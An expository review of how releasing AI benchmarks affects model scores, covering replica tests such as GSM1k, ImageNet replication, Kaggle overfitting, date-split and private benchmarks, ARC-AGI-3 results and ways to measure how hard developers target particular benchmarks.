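GSM8k is a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024, the best models had reported scores above 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some models had been trained on the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by building GSM1k, a replica with 1,205 problems.

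Annotators saw three GSM8k problems that take about the same number of steps to solve, then wrote new ones with that many steps, without using language models. The team requested problems of each step count in the same proportion as in GSM8k. Other annotators solved every new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from it. After a final audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8k, which can make a problem harder for a model, so the team removed another 170 problems to make the two sets match.

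Matching steps and answer sizes doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, so the team also tested the new problems on people. Participants saw four GSM8k problems and one new one, and were rewarded for spotting the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In a contest, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. This suggests that the new problems are no harder, although a modest difference could go undetected with so few people.

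Zhang and colleagues then ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. In principle this is the best check, because these models can't have memorised GSM8k, so any gap must come from a difference in difficulty. But both models are very weak at arithmetic, and a difference in difficulty can fail to show up when scores are near zero.

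### What the gap measures

Suppose an old model came out before a benchmark and a new one came out two years after it:

| | Old model | New model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Replica | 40% | 74% | 34 points |

The old model's equal scores suggest that the two tests are equally hard. Six points of the new model's rise are therefore specific to the original questions. The other 34 points also appear on questions the new model can't have seen, so they come from practice or from greater ability. But the replica can't show how many of those 34 points are due to the release.

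The same four scores could result from a release effect of 6 points or 30 points. Developers may have ignored the benchmark, except that some of its answers leaked into their training data. The new model would then have scored 74% on the public test without the release, so the effect is 6 points. Or developers may have spent two years training for exactly this kind of question. Without the release, the new model would then have scored only 50%, and the effect is 30 points.

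A gap of zero is just as ambiguous. If the new model scored 80% on both tests, none of its 40-point gain would be specific to the original items, but the release could still have caused all of the gain, some of it or none. A replica therefore can't show whether a release caused the ability gains that critics of benchmarking fear most.

The six-point difference between 80% and 74% is usually part of the release effect, because nobody can memorise questions before they are public, unless the benchmark's questions were already on the web before its release. On the logit scale, the difference is 0.34, or about 2.7 months of progress at 1.5 logits a year.

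Replicas are more useful when combined with other designs. A researcher could fit one interrupted time series to the public scores and another to the same models' replica scores. If the slope rises at release by 0.3 logits a year on the public test and by 0.2 on the replica, a third of the apparent effect is specific to the published items. The remaining 0.2 could still come from new training methods or other confounders.

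Both tests also need many questions. With 1,200 on each, the six-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 points. If each had only 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the interval would be about −2 to 14 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Which models had memorised GSM8k?

The models Zhang and colleagues tested between April and July 2024 scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, which is more convincing than a gap in a single model. The leading models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap. Some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k, perhaps because it is slightly easier. If it is, the true item-specific gains are a little larger than the measured gaps.

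Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model over 25 times its size.

A small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaked answers. The researchers think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems anyway, so having seen the answers adds nothing to their scores. Models that score above 95% also have very little room for a gap.

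A large gap also doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, so Zhang and colleagues compared each model's gap with the probability it assigned to the GSM8k test questions, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and this grader may have passed on information about GSM8k's solutions. Other developers may have trained their models on close imitations of the questions, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores.

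A replica can also miss much of the effect of releasing a benchmark. OpenAI published GSM8k with a separate set of training problems, which anyone could use to train a model. That training would raise scores on GSM1k too, so none of its effect would appear in the gap between GSM8k and GSM1k scores.

### When every model does worse on the copy

Replicas have a longer history in image recognition. Researchers had spent nearly ten years improving scores on two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and many expected that their models had become too closely fitted to those images. This can happen without memorising if researchers keep whichever designs score best.

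In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps that had produced the original test sets, collecting 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs from Flickr, the original source, that users had uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress.

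For any one model, the fall has three possible sources:

fall = item-specific gain on the old images + extra difficulty of the new images + chance

With 10,000 images, chance could account for about one point. To separate the other two explanations, item-specific gain and harder images, Recht and colleagues compared models. Item-specific gain should vary between models, because some resulted from much more tuning on the old images than others. But the best ImageNet model lost 10.7 points, the much earlier neural network AlexNet lost 12.5, and an even older method lost 11.0. The models' ranking also hardly changed. Harder images are the likelier explanation, because they would lower every model's score by a similar amount. The researchers acknowledge that the results would look the same if years of tuning had somehow raised every model's score equally.

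They also argue that better models lost fewer points, the opposite of what we would expect from tuning. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5. But this argument depends on the scale. In logits, the best model lost more (1.06) than the weakest (0.78), though chance could just about explain that difference, and so could new images that vary more in difficulty than the old ones. A modest item-specific gain among the best CIFAR-10 models is therefore hard to rule out.

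The new ImageNet images were harder than the originals, even though the team had tried to match their difficulty. The team measured difficulty by the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the object in its label, which was 73% for the replica and 71% for the original. When the team instead chose the images with the highest agreement, averaging 93%, models scored 2 points higher than on the original. All of the images had correct labels, but the choice of which to include moved scores by 14 points, more than the fall the team was trying to explain.

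Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had failed because about ten workers per image give only a rough estimate of agreement. In a hypothetical pool, 90% of people would recognise the object in a clear image and 60% in an unclear one. A researcher shows each image to ten people and keeps it if at least nine recognise the object. About 74% of the clear images pass, and about 5% of the unclear ones. If the pool contains four unclear images for every clear one, a fifth of those that pass will be unclear images that seem easier than they are because their ten workers happened to recognise the object unusually often.

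ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the unclear images, while the new pool from Flickr still contained many. Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per image. Agreement was 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for the replica, so the replica was harder. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

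The same mistake could make a replica of a language benchmark too hard, so that every model would wrongly appear to have memorised the original. Measuring difficulty again with new people after choosing the questions avoids this. The GSM1k team did so with a timed contest, which it held after selecting the problems by other criteria.

### How much can developers gain by reusing a test?

A test's creators could get a replica of exactly the right difficulty by setting aside a random half of the questions before anyone sees them. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, similarly splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the rankings during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. Competitors receive all the questions but none of the answers, and don't know which questions belong to which part. They therefore can't memorise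 answers, so the gap between their public and private scores measures only what they gain by submitting repeatedly and keeping what works.

This gain is usually tiny. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, 34 of which were scored by simple accuracy. In the four largest of those 34, with up to 35,247 submissions each, scores on the two parts were nearly the same. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the public score was at most about one point too high. Five smaller competitions had bigger gaps, but each had a very small test set or a split that wasn't properly random. One used brain recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to prevent the problem.

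Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (autumn 2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by deliberately breaking the rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, such as how fast it learns, then compared the version that scored best on the test set with the version they would have picked using separate data.

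Choosing the model version on the test set raised scores by only about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and a little over 1 point on MRPC, where models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both selection methods picked the same version. The CIFAR-10 gain disappeared on the replica from Recht and colleagues, so it was specific to the original test items. On MRPC, where models score around 84%, the gain is about 0.1 logits, or less than a month of progress at 1.5 logits a year.

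These results may be too reassuring for language models, for two reasons. First, popular benchmarks are often much smaller than Kaggle's. On a test of 198 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will typically score about 3.3 points too high or too low by chance. If a developer picks the best of five equally good versions, its score would therefore be up to 3.8 points too high on average, though the excess would be smaller in practice because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions. With 10,000 questions, the upper limit would be about half a point. Second, Fregonara and colleagues studied a single search at a time, while thousands of developers may reuse a popular benchmark for years.

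The other reason is that developers of language models see much more than a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) starts from a common explanation for why reusing a test does so little harm, which is that developers respond mainly to clear new records. Records are rare, so each submission reveals little about the test. But modern benchmarks often report results on many tasks. One model may be best at mathematics, another at translation, and a third may be best for a user who cares equally about both. More models then count as record-setters, and each reveals something new about the hidden questions.

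Allouah and Duchi prove that this can greatly increase the number of questions a test needs. With a fixed number of tasks, the number of questions needed to keep the best scores accurate grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But if the number of tasks also grows in proportion to log(k), the number of questions needed grows with √k in the worst case. For a million submissions, log(k) is about 14 and √k is 1,000, although the actual number of questions also depends on constants.

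They then attacked four real language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a "router" that sent each question to one of two existing models at random. After thousands of submissions, they combined the routers that had done well by letting them vote on which model should answer each question. The final router had learned nothing about language or mathematics, so any advantage over the random routers came from the feedback.

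In one version, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. In the other, it saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten that router on every task. With the task scores, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on new ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only overall records. The 90th percentile of the error in the best published score, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.4 points with task scores and 4.1 without them.

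Ordinary developers don't do this, and Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often normal work on models has the same problem. Their result is better read as a warning about what is possible. The evidence so far suggests that honest tuning adds about a point or less on a reasonably large test, while leaked answers or a deliberate attack can add around eight points. Neither figure measures gains from practice or ability.

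### Tests divided by date

Writing a replica is expensive, but programming and mathematics contests regularly publish new problems on known dates. A researcher can therefore compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) set up this comparison with problems from the programming site Codeforces (2010 to 2023) and the puzzle site Project Euler (2001 to 2023). Most coding benchmarks are released all at once, so their problems all come either before or after a model's training data ends. A researcher would then have to compare two benchmarks, which might differ in many other ways.

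Contests can also get harder over time, which would look like memorising. Testing models whose training data end on different dates helps to separate the two:

| Training data ends | Score on 2022 problems | Score on 2023 problems | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: December 2021 | 30% | 24% | 0.31 logits |
| Model B: December 2022 | 50% | 36% | 0.58 logits |

Model A can't have seen either year's problems, so its lower score on the 2023 problems suggests that they are harder. Model B could have seen the 2022 problems, and its score falls by 0.27 logits more than Model A's. If a harder year lowers both models' scores by the same number of logits, this difference is an estimate of Model B's item-specific gain. Like a replica, the comparison can't detect gains from practising on earlier contests, because that practice helps equally with both years.

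Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared whole datasets instead of single questions. They ran 12 models, from the GPT-3 series to LLaMA and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Of the 192 pairs of a model and a dataset, 136 had a dataset that came out before the end of the model's training data, and 56 had one that came out afterwards. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the score it would get by always giving the most common answer. Models did so significantly more often on the datasets they could have seen.

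To check whether the older datasets were simply easier, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be hard for language models, including GSM8k, and looked at how well models did on the remaining datasets after training specifically for them. Those scores had almost no relation to the dataset's release date (R² = 0.001). They also compared the two groups of datasets within each model, because newer models are usually better and could have seen more of the datasets. The difference was still significant.

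Between two successive versions in the GPT-3 series, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. A general improvement should have raised scores on both.

Li and Flanigan's comparison comes closer to measuring a release effect than a replica does. A dataset's release often makes training examples public along with the test questions, and a model can learn the task from those examples without memorising any answers. The comparison includes the effect of this learning, which the difference between scores on the original test and a replica leaves out. But it can't separate learning from examples from memorising answers. It also covers only what reaches a model through its training data, so it would miss any progress made because a developer read about the benchmark and invented a better training method.

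The researchers looked for direct evidence of practice in the data used to turn LLaMA into two other models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of a task called RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. This is weak evidence because scores on tasks with no examples in the data changed by between −23.2 and +24.2 points.

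Release dates can also mislead. FOMC, a dataset about statements by the US central bank, came out after OpenAI had collected the training data for its GPT-3 models, yet later versions did very well on it. Li and Flanigan point out that FOMC's creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing, and OpenAI may have used those queries to update its models. Dividing a test by date therefore requires knowing when each question first reached a developer's servers, which can be well before its official release.

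## Do benchmarks with hidden tests see slower progress?

If having a benchmark's questions helps developers raise their scores, progress should be slower on benchmarks that keep their questions secret. Many benchmarks already keep them secret, so researchers can compare these with public ones without writing new tests. But this comparison is limited evidence, because developers can optimize for a benchmark without seeing its questions.

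### Four degrees of secrecy

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (the skill it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so). Benchmark builders differ in how much they hide:

| What is secret | Example | What developers can still do |
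|---|---|---|
| The answers | Kaggle competitions | Practise on the real questions |
| The questions, apart from some examples | ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games | Study the format and write similar questions |
| All of the questions | SEAL, a group of leaderboards from the company Scale AI | Train for the subjects covered and compete for first place |
| The test's existence | None that outsiders could know of | Nothing aimed at this test |

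Developers can target a hidden test as long as they know it exists, and some test builders want them to prepare. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, publishes 400 training tasks for ARC-AGI-2 so that test-takers can learn the format and basic concepts (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). OpenAI trained a version of its o3 model on the public training tasks of the earlier ARC-AGI-1, and that version scored 75.7% on hidden tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

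Comparing public tests with hidden ones estimates the effect of giving developers the questions, not the effect of a full release. Suppose that a year after a test is written, the best model would score 30% if nobody had announced the test, 38% if its builders had announced it but hidden the questions, and 40% if they had published everything. The effect of a full release is 10 points, but comparing the public version with the hidden one gives only 2, because developers tried to improve their scores on both.

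Hiding tests can also change what developers work on. Truong and colleagues review economic models in which people spread their effort more widely when they don't know how much each task will count. If developers behave this way, the 2 points would partly reflect narrower training for the public test.

Hidden questions may not stay hidden, because model developers could keep the ones that benchmark builders send to their closed models. The hidden test would then be more like a public one, and the comparison would understate the effect of access.

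### Do public tests saturate sooner?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared public and private tests as part of a wider study of saturation. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They dropped those that appeared in fewer than five reports, lacked a usable leaderboard or involved more than text, then added others to fill gaps, ending with 60 benchmarks.

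For each one, they took the top five scores on its leaderboard and compared the gap between first and fifth with the size of gap that chance might produce:

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s1 and s5 are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is near 1 when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart, and near 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With a standard error of 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five were spread over 11.4 points, which gives an index of 0.22.

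This standard error is larger than the usual one because Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and they wanted to keep the largest from dominating. With the full 500 questions, MATH-500 would have had a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14. They report that using the full number of questions leaves the benchmarks in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stay in the same saturation category, out of five.

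By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones were of similar age and had similar indices, and the difference in indices was not statistically meaningful. A regression that adjusted for age, number of questions and other properties also found no reliable association between secrecy and saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding test data doesn't appear to prevent saturation once a benchmark is widely used. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say more bluntly that private test sets have "no protective effect".

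Four private benchmarks are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, so that all 29 saturated benchmarks were public, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a split at least that unlikely, gives a p-value of about 11% for this case, the largest possible difference in favour of private tests.

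Comparing indices uses more information than counting saturated benchmarks, but the study could still reliably detect only a large difference. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.35 across benchmarks, private tests would have to average about 0.5 lower than public ones for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, the average index differed by 0.09 between the newest group of benchmarks (0.51) and the oldest (0.60).

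The index also measures how closely the top models are bunched, not how fast they improved. LiveBench, which is updated regularly to keep answers from leaking, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching well below the maximum score "stagnation" to distinguish it from true saturation, but the formula gives both a high value. If the best five models had been stuck at 30% for three years, the index would still be high.

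Scores from a single date also cannot show how long saturation took. If a public test saturated within one year of release and a private test took four, a researcher who checked them after five years would find both saturated. To compare their speed, the researcher would need a series of scores for each.

The choice of benchmarks may also have masked a difference. A private test that developers ignore is unlikely to appear in five of their reports, so the study would tend to miss the tests that developers target least. Builders may also hide tests because they expect developers to target them. Progress on those tests could then be as fast as on public ones even if secrecy slowed it considerably.

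### Fast progress on hidden games

ARC-AGI-3 provides a series of scores on hidden questions. In each of its games, a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing on a grid of coloured squares. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing developers' models, and 55 private games for a competition. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones and deliberately different.

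The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no leading model reached 1% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which came out after the launch, still scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, a newsletter writer, gives the next two records in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give the two after those:

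| Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists a later score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, although this came from a version tuned differently from the one Anthropic released.

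Hiding the questions doesn't prevent fast progress. But the scores aren't enough to determine whether progress would have been slower without the release, or faster if ARC Prize had published all the games. Developers had 25 games to practise on, and ARC Prize had previewed the format in the summer of 2025. Over the same months, developers were also improving their models in ways unrelated to ARC-AGI-3.

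Comparing these scores with those on a public benchmark is not a good way to measure the effect of hiding questions. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 5.8 logits from March to September, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 1.65 logits in about a year. This gap doesn't show that hiding questions speeds up progress, because the two benchmarks test different skills and came out when models were improving at different rates.

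They also use different scoring rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a model's score for each level it completes is based on the human number of actions divided by the model's number, squared. A model that needs three times as many actions as the human baseline gets 11%, and one that needs 1.3 times as many gets 59%. A moderate gain in efficiency can therefore produce a much larger gain in score. This probably explains only part of the rise, because ARC Prize found that the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

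The human baseline also seems to have changed. In March, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize described it as the median player who completed the level, which is an easier standard. This may be why the April revision of the technical report gives Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50%, twice the figure The Decoder reported in March. Such a change could double a low score, but it couldn't explain a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

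The test software matters more. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. On the same games, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second. A researcher who switched harnesses halfway through a series could therefore mistake a 37-point increase caused by the switch for progress.

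ARC-AGI-3 also shows how little the saturation index has to do with speed. The four leading models in The Decoder's launch report scored between 0% and 0.37%. If we treat the 55 semi-private games as the questions, the formula gives an index of 0.97, or very high saturation. In late July, Opus 5 was at 30.2% and no other model was above 7.8%. The index had therefore fallen to at most 0.27 during some of the fastest progress on any benchmark.

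### Public and hidden parts of one benchmark

Some benchmarks have both a public and a hidden part, so researchers can test the same models on both. If the two parts are equally difficult, a higher score on the public part suggests an item-specific gain, as does a higher score on an original benchmark than on its replica.

ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are harder than its public ones by design. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in ARC Prize's own tests. Given the difference in difficulty, this gap isn't evidence that the model had memorised anything. Still, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on the public games, because both models were released after the games.

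The two sets of scores are also easy to confuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the official score of 7.8% with the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained by changing two settings. But OpenAI's article is titled *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which fits a rise from 13.3% (about threefold) better than a rise from 7.8% (almost fivefold). OpenAI's figure was therefore probably for the public games. If so, part of the apparent improvement comes from comparing easier games with harder ones.

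ARC-AGI-2 is better suited to the comparison, because ARC Prize tried to make its public and hidden evaluation sets equally difficult. Land (2026) reports in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that his system solved 76.1% of the public set and 72.9% of the semi-private one. With 120 tasks in each set, chance could easily produce a gap of 3.2 points. The precautions against leaks could also have contributed, since Land says a rule against AI providers retaining data lowered his system's accuracy on the semi-private tasks.

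*SWE-Bench Pro*, a software benchmark from Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks in three parts. Scale AI has published 731 tasks from public code repositories and withheld 858 from other public repositories and 276 based on code owned by startups. According to Wombatech, a website that tracks the results, the best scores under Scale AI's standard conditions in June 2026 were 59.1% on the public part and 47.1% on the startups' code.

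This 12-point gap, or 0.48 logits, is weak evidence of an item-specific gain because the higher score is from GPT-5.4 and the lower one is from Opus 4.6. Even if both scores were from the same model, the gap might exist because the startups' code is harder to work with.

The 858 held-back tasks would make a much better comparison, because they come from the same sort of repositories as the public tasks. But Scale Labs says it won't publish results for the held-back tasks on its public leaderboards. If it did, and included models from before the benchmark's release, researchers could check whether a gap between scores on the public and held-back tasks opened only after the release. Such a gap would measure the effect of access to the public tasks. Like the gap between a benchmark and its replica, though, it wouldn't include the effect of practice that raised scores on both sets of tasks.

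The series of public scores also has gaps. Scale AI's public leaderboard had no results for GPT-5.6, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra when Morph, a software company, checked it on 14 September 2026. A researcher would have to test these models or rely on their developers' own scores.

### Simulating public and private benchmarks

A simulation can run the same world with and without secrecy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* models six AI developers over 40 monthly rounds, along with consumers, funders, a regulator and the media. Each developer has an ability level in each of six areas, including reasoning, coding and knowledge, and divides its budget between research, safety and product development. Developers, funders and the regulator follow fixed rules in some runs, while language models make their decisions in others.

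The researchers compared a world where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were private. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a developer's score and its users' satisfaction, giving most weight to users whose needs matched the test. In the runs with language models, making the tests private shrank the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs.

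This happens because the simulation assumes that a private test weights skills slightly differently from its public version. Suppose a developer's ability is 60 out of 100 in knowledge and 80 in reasoning. If the public version of a clinical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the developer scores 67. If the private version weights them at 45% and 55%, it scores 71. Its model and its users' satisfaction haven't changed, so the gap between score and satisfaction grows by 4 points.

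When the researchers made the tests private but kept the weights the same, this pattern disappeared. Each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce. The main result therefore depends on the assumed difference in weights. That difference combines the effects of memorised answers, practice on the task and differences in how builders write hidden questions, and the simulation can't separate them.

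It also does not measure the speed of progress directly. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities differently. For 11 of the 13 benchmarks, secrecy had no detectable effect through the developers' abilities. But this result applies to the simulated developers, who start with a fairly accurate idea of what each benchmark rewards, whether it is public or private.

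Repeating the simulation reduces the role of chance but can't show that its assumptions are right. The researchers chose the weights and the rules for user satisfaction, and some results depend on such choices. When they included a test of specialist expertise from the start, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. One is that a hidden test will overstate models' abilities when it gives extra credit for skills developers have already concentrated on.

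The researchers could also use the simulation to study the effect of releasing a benchmark, though it doesn't currently vary release because benchmarks appear in a preset order. They could remove one benchmark, rerun the simulation and compare how fast abilities grew. This would give the exact effect of release in the simulated world, but its size would depend on how strongly they had assumed developers respond to benchmarks, which is what we would need to measure in the real world.

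## How can one measure how hard developers aim at a benchmark?

Leading companies never mention most benchmarks, while a few appear in almost every company's announcements. Because developers' responses vary so much, studying release by itself works poorly. Suppose a release raises the pace of progress by 0.3 logits a year if developers adopt the benchmark as a target and does nothing if they don't. If they adopt one benchmark in ten, the average effect of a release is only 0.03 logits a year, which takes about 100 times as much data to detect as an effect of 0.3.

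It makes more sense to ask whether scores speed up more on the benchmarks that developers aim at harder. Medical researchers call this a dose-response design. Here the dose is targeting, meaning the effort a developer puts into raising its score on a particular benchmark:

change in slope at release = a + c × targeting + error

Each benchmark is one observation. The change on a benchmark that nobody targets is a, and c is the extra change for each unit of targeting. If targeting runs from 0 to 10, and scores speed up by 0.5 logits a year on untargeted benchmarks and 0.8 on the most heavily targeted ones, then a is 0.5 and c is 0.03. The untargeted benchmarks are the comparison series.

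As with difference-in-differences, this works only if the two groups would otherwise have sped up equally. But developers work hardest on skills that customers pay for, such as coding, and those skills would probably have improved quickly without any benchmark. Comparing a popular coding benchmark with an ignored coding benchmark is therefore safer, despite the risk of interference between them.

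### What companies choose to announce

Companies' launch announcements are the easiest evidence of targeting to collect. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied the announcements for 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned, merging minor variants of the same test, and found 231. No benchmarks were mentioned for 27 of the releases.

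Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. By contrast, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, though the tenth most common benchmark appeared in only 24.5%.

These figures understate how many benchmarks developers ignore, because they cover only benchmarks that appeared in at least one announcement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) took its own sample of 56 benchmarks and looked for them in 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Only a handful appeared, and MMLU appeared most often.

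Several methods can turn such records into a measure of targeting. Baack and colleagues multiply the number of developers that highlight a benchmark by the number of releases that highlight it, then take the square root. A benchmark highlighted in nine releases scores 6 if those releases come from four developers, and 3 if they all come from one. The formula stops companies that launch many models from dominating the ranking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule, keeping a benchmark if at least two of five recent launch reports include it in their main results.

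But a single number per benchmark can be misleading. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, ranked first among models with public weights but fourteenth among closed ones. Since 94 of the 139 models had public weights and only 35 were closed, the overall ranking may be a poor guide to what the developers of the strongest closed models aim at.

Announcements also show what a company wants to advertise, which may not be what it worked on. A company can train hard for a test, do badly and leave the score out of its announcement, or report a test it never trained for because customers expect to see it. Baack and colleagues think the highlighted benchmarks are unlikely to match the full set that companies use internally. Their study also left out model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a launch.

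The date of the first announcement can also be later than when a developer started aiming at the benchmark. In 36 cases, a developer helped create a benchmark that it then used to advertise its model, so it could have been working on the skill long before the benchmark came out.

### Evidence from training

A developer's own account of how it trained a model is more direct evidence. In a technical report, a team might say that it tried several mixtures of training data and kept the one that did best on MMLU. In one known case of targeting, OpenAI trained a version of o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. But a company's silence is very weak evidence that it didn't target a benchmark, so a researcher who measured targeting by counting such statements would rate the most candid companies highest.

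Researchers could also look for training data that resembles the benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how developers can pick training examples so close to the test questions that the effect is similar to memorising. If the data are public, researchers can count the examples that share a benchmark's format and subject. However, only 10 of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues studied were fully open-source rather than just open-weight.

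For the other models, a researcher would need to know which practice environments, programs in which a model attempts tasks and a computer marks the results, the company had built or bought. Even with a full list, the company's purpose would often be unclear. A company that buys 1,000 software-repair tasks may want to raise its score on SWE-bench Verified or to sell more subscriptions to programmers.

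Some targeting leaves no trace in the training data. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying the team behind its Llama 4 models "used different models for different benchmarks". Choosing the best model for each test raises scores without extra training.

### Repeated submissions to a leaderboard

Some leaderboards record how often each company submits a model. On Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources of data on 243 models and about two million of these comparisons, from January 2024 to April 2025.

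"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, shortly before launching Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

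To see how much this could help, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

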